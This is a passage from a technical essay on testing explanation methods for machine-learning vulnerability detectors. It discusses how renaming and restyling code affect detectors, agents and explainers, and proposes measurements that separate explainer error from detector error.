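Shen and colleagues also found a limit to this effect. They selected 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models for the type. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Names matter less when the surrounding code contains the answer, but for many vulnerabilities it doesn't. For example, whether `store` overflows depends on the size of `buf`, which isn't given in the function, so a detector has to guess and may use the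 names to do so.

Agents can search a whole codebase and run tools, but they also depend on names. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, from October 2026, tests whether an agent can produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, succeeded in 63.3 per cent of attempts on the original code, 66.7 per cent after reformatting and only 23.3 per cent after identifiers were renamed. Layout changes did no harm here, although they had badly misled the fine-tuned classifiers of 2023. When the researchers told the agent which edit they had applied and let it rewrite the code first, it regained 25.9 points on average for artificial edits of this kind. Evidently the agent could find many of the bugs, but the new names had misled it. The researchers again measured only success and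 did not compare explanations.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the graph-based detectors in the 2023 renaming experiment by Hu and colleagues. IVDetect builds its vectors partly from names, so changes in its explanations may be justified. But the version of Reveal that Imgrund and colleagues trained lost only about one point when variables were given random names. If the version Hu and colleagues used was equally insensitive to names, most of the change in its explanations came from the explainers. However, a stable overall score is weak evidence of such insensitivity. In the clone study, GPT-OSS-20B's F1 score on one dataset rose by 0.3 points after the edits, while 7.5 per cent of its answers switched between right and wrong.

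### Fixing the bug and fixing the detector

A programmer with a bug to fix can fairly reply that it doesn't matter whether the explainer or the detector is at fault. Renaming leaves the bug where it was, so an explanation that has moved is unhelpful either way. This is a good defence of the test, as long as we read the score as a result for the detector and the explainer together. The low scores of 2023 then mean that programmers shouldn't rely on those combinations.

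The developers of such a tool can't tell from the score what to repair. A better explainer won't help if the detector really bases its verdict on names, nor will retraining the detector if the explainer gives a different answer on every run.

Imgrund and colleagues describe an explanation that was useless for the first purpose but valuable for the second. LineVul correctly flagged a function from the PHP interpreter that contains a type confusion bug: the code takes a value from a hash table and converts it to a number without checking its type. LineVul's attention scores pointed to a line that fills a small matrix with zeros, which would have taught a programmer nothing about the bug. But the tokens with the highest scores in that line, `float` and the double braces, had occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions in the training data and only 67 others, although just 7 per cent of the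 functions in the dataset are vulnerable. The detector had apparently learned to treat such a matrix as a sign of vulnerability. When the researchers wrote the numbers in that line differently and changed the layout slightly, LineVul no longer flagged the function.

An explainer trained to give consistent explanations might have pointed to the type conversion both before and after such an edit. That would have been better for the programmer, but nobody would have found out about the matrix.

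### Explanations that never change

An explainer that always marks the same positions would score perfectly on stability, so staying the same is also not a sufficient reason to trust an explanation.

A real explainer can come close to this without anyone noticing. Imgrund and colleagues trained CodeT5+ to detect vulnerabilities in three ways, using the original code, uniformly formatted code, and code reduced to a plain sequence of tokens. The three detectors' balanced accuracies on the original test functions were very different, at 94.6, 83.2 and 59.5 per cent respectively. Yet all three located vulnerabilities equally well, with scores identical to two decimal places. The highest-ranked line was vulnerable in 38.67 per cent of functions, at least one of the top three lines in 64.64 per cent, and at least one of the top five in 71.82 per cent.

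These percentages are consistent with a test set of 181 functions, so chance could have produced one match, but it is very unlikely to have produced all of them. The three rankings were probably almost identical. The researchers scored each line by adding up the attention its tokens receive in the network's first layer. A short round of training for a new task probably changes that layer very little, and adding up the scores favours long lines whatever the verdict is. With LineVul, the same method produced slightly different results for the three kinds of training (40.3, 39.8 and 41.4 per cent), so it is at least somewhat sensitive to the model.

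After the code was restyled, CodeT5+ located vulnerabilities as well as before or slightly better, although its verdicts were much worse. Imgrund and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the right code but reaches the wrong verdicts. The identical scores suggest the simpler reading that the ranking has little to do with the verdicts.

One way to detect this problem is to run the explainer on a detector with random weights. If the explanations look much the same as those for the trained detector, they can't be describing anything it learned in training.

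### Checking explanations against known vulnerable lines

An explainer that always marks the same positions will usually miss the bug, so comparing explanations with lines known to be vulnerable catches many useless explainers that a consistency test would miss. PGExplainer, for instance, gave consistent explanations but was poor at locating vulnerabilities.

This check is needed even when fidelity is high, because an explanation can preserve the detector's verdict and still leave out most of the bug. *Beyond Fidelity*, the 2024 comparison of explainers for vulnerability detectors, reports fidelity between 74 and 92 per cent for GNNExplainer on IVDetect, with test programs from a public collection of known flaws. The explanations covered 7 to 64 per cent of the lines that trigger the vulnerability and 18 to 66 per cent of the lines that a fix would change.

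Pintore and colleagues measured the same kind of agreement for language-model detectors in 2025. They score every line between 0 and 1 for its influence on the verdict and compare the scores with the known vulnerable lines, using a Jaccard score that allows partial membership in a set, so they don't need a cut-off such as the top five lines. They calculated influence from attention, with Integrated Gradients, and with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models. They conclude that lines without any vulnerability consistently influence the verdicts. Because they used three methods, it is harder to attribute this result to a weakness of one explainer.

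*Beyond Fidelity* attributes poor localisation to the detectors as well as the explainers. It repaired some vulnerabilities by hand, and the detectors still flagged many of the repaired versions as vulnerable. They raised fewer false alarms on the original patches, which suggests that they had learned what typical patches look like but not how the vulnerabilities work.

The list of known vulnerable lines may also be wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that a widely used dataset labels as vulnerable. They confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23 and couldn't decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If a function has no vulnerability, the localisation accuracy of every explanation is zero, or meaningless if the dataset lists some of its lines as vulnerable anyway.

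Localisation accuracy is more informative when testers measure it on both versions of the code. In the example with two rules, the renaming makes a correct explanation move from the copy to the assignment, where the mistake is. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the explanation moved towards the mistake or away from it.

### Separating the causes

Four further measurements can help to divide the blame between explainer and model. None is conclusive when used alone.

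The cheapest, as mentioned earlier, is to explain unchanged code more than once. Let R₁ be the average overlap between repeated runs on the original, R₂ the same for the edited version, and E the overlap between the two versions. The loss that the edit causes is then about

(R₁ + R₂)/2 − E.

R₂ matters because the explainer may be less consistent on the edited code, for example if several statements now have almost equal scores. The 2026 agent study includes a comparable control for performance. The average success rate on unchanged code stayed between 62 and 65 per cent whether the researchers ran each task once or nine times, so chance can't explain a fall to 23 per cent.

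After ruling out randomness, testers can measure fidelity on both versions of the program. If the explanation of the renamed program doesn't reproduce the model's prediction, the explainer has failed on that version. If both explanations reproduce the predictions well, the tester can check whether the statements from the first explanation still suffice in the renamed program. In the example with two rules, the copy scores 0.6 before the renaming and 0 after it, so it no longer suffices and the explainer was right to drop it. If the old statements had still sufficed, the model would have had several sufficient sets, and the explainer would have switched between them unnecessarily.

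This check is only as reliable as the fidelity measure it uses, and two such measures gave very different results for Robin's explanations of the same classifier.

Another comparison uses a model that can't see names, such as a detector that replaces all variables with placeholders. Testing it with a renaming amounts to running the explainer twice on the same input. Other edits are more informative. If adding a junk line changes the explanation, for example, the change can't be due to what the detector associates with particular names.

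A model that reads names but gives them no weight would be more useful. Renaming would then change the model's input but not the reasons for its output, so any change in the explanation beyond the explainer's usual variation would be an error by the explainer. Nobody seems to know how to train such a model reliably. Shen and colleagues trained CodeBERT to summarise code with anonymous names, and found that misleading names still lowered its score from 18.5 to 13.8. With ordinary training, the score fell from 19.5 to 9.8, so training on anonymous names removed about half of the loss. Risse and Böhme found that training on edited code restored about two thirds of the lost performance when the test used the same edit. When the test used a different edit, the model performed worse than it did without such training.

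Hiding a feature can also make the detector much weaker. The version of CodeT5+ that receives no layout information has the same accuracy before and after restyling, only 59.5 per cent. We can't use its explanations to learn what the stronger version was doing.

The most direct approach is to compare the model's internal vectors for the two versions layer by layer. This is possible after a renaming because every node or statement has a counterpart in the other version. If the vectors and gradients are almost the same but the explanations are not, the explainer is magnifying a small difference. If the vectors differ, the result is harder to interpret, because the difference may lie in something that doesn't affect the verdict. The experiments with variable roles showed that a model can represent information without clearly using it.

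Exchanging vectors between the two runs avoids this problem. The tester runs the detector on the renamed program, but replaces one statement's vector with the one from the original program. In the example with two rules, restoring the copy statement's original vector would raise the score from 0.5 to 1.1, which shows that the name in that statement added 0.6. For a graph-based detector, exchanging a node's starting vector has the same effect as restoring the old names in that statement alone. The resulting code wouldn't compile, but the detector can still analyse it.

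### What the unchanged-label filter leaves behind

Nearly every test of this kind keeps only programs whose label survives the edit, and this filter affects which kinds of case remain.

Suppose the detector with two rules flags 100 functions, of which 30 contain only the suspicious name, 30 contain both the name and the suspicious arithmetic, and 40 contain only the arithmetic. Renaming removes the first group from the comparison, because nothing is left to support the label. The second group keeps its label, but the most important statement changes. In the third group, neither the label nor the most important statement changes. A perfect explainer therefore picks the same statement before and after renaming for 40 of the 70 remaining functions, a score of 0.57.

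A detector that depends more on names might have 60 functions in the first group, 10 in the second and 30 in the third. The filter leaves 40 functions, and the perfect explainer gives the same explanation before and after the edit for 30 of them, so its score rises to 0.75. The explanations look steadier even though the detector is worse and the explainer is the same. We therefore can't compare scores for different detectors unless we also know how many functions the filter removed for each one.

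These numbers are invented, but real detectors differ just as much in how many labels they keep. On the collection of C programs in the clone study, CodeBERT and the tree-based detector xASTNN both recognised about 99 per cent of the clone pairs before the edits. After all 51 edits, CodeBERT recognised 53 per cent and xASTNN 88 per cent. A study of explanations that used the usual filter would keep at most 54 per cent of the clones CodeBERT had recognised and at most 90 per cent of those xASTNN had, so it would compare explanations on two quite different sets of clones. Overall accuracy can hide this, because clone pairs may be a small part of the data. On another dataset, only 24 per cent of CodeBERT's answers changed from right to wrong, but its recall fell from 93 to 16 per cent, so the filter would remove more than four fifths of the clones CodeBERT had recognised.

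Testers can at least report how many programs the filter removes. They could also test explainers on the removed programs by explaining the score for "vulnerable" in both versions, even though one score falls below the threshold. The edit changed something that mattered to the model in these programs, so a good explainer's output should usually change too, in the statements' scores if not in their order. If an explainer's output changes no more for these programs than for the others, its explanations don't reflect the model's behaviour, even if they are stable.
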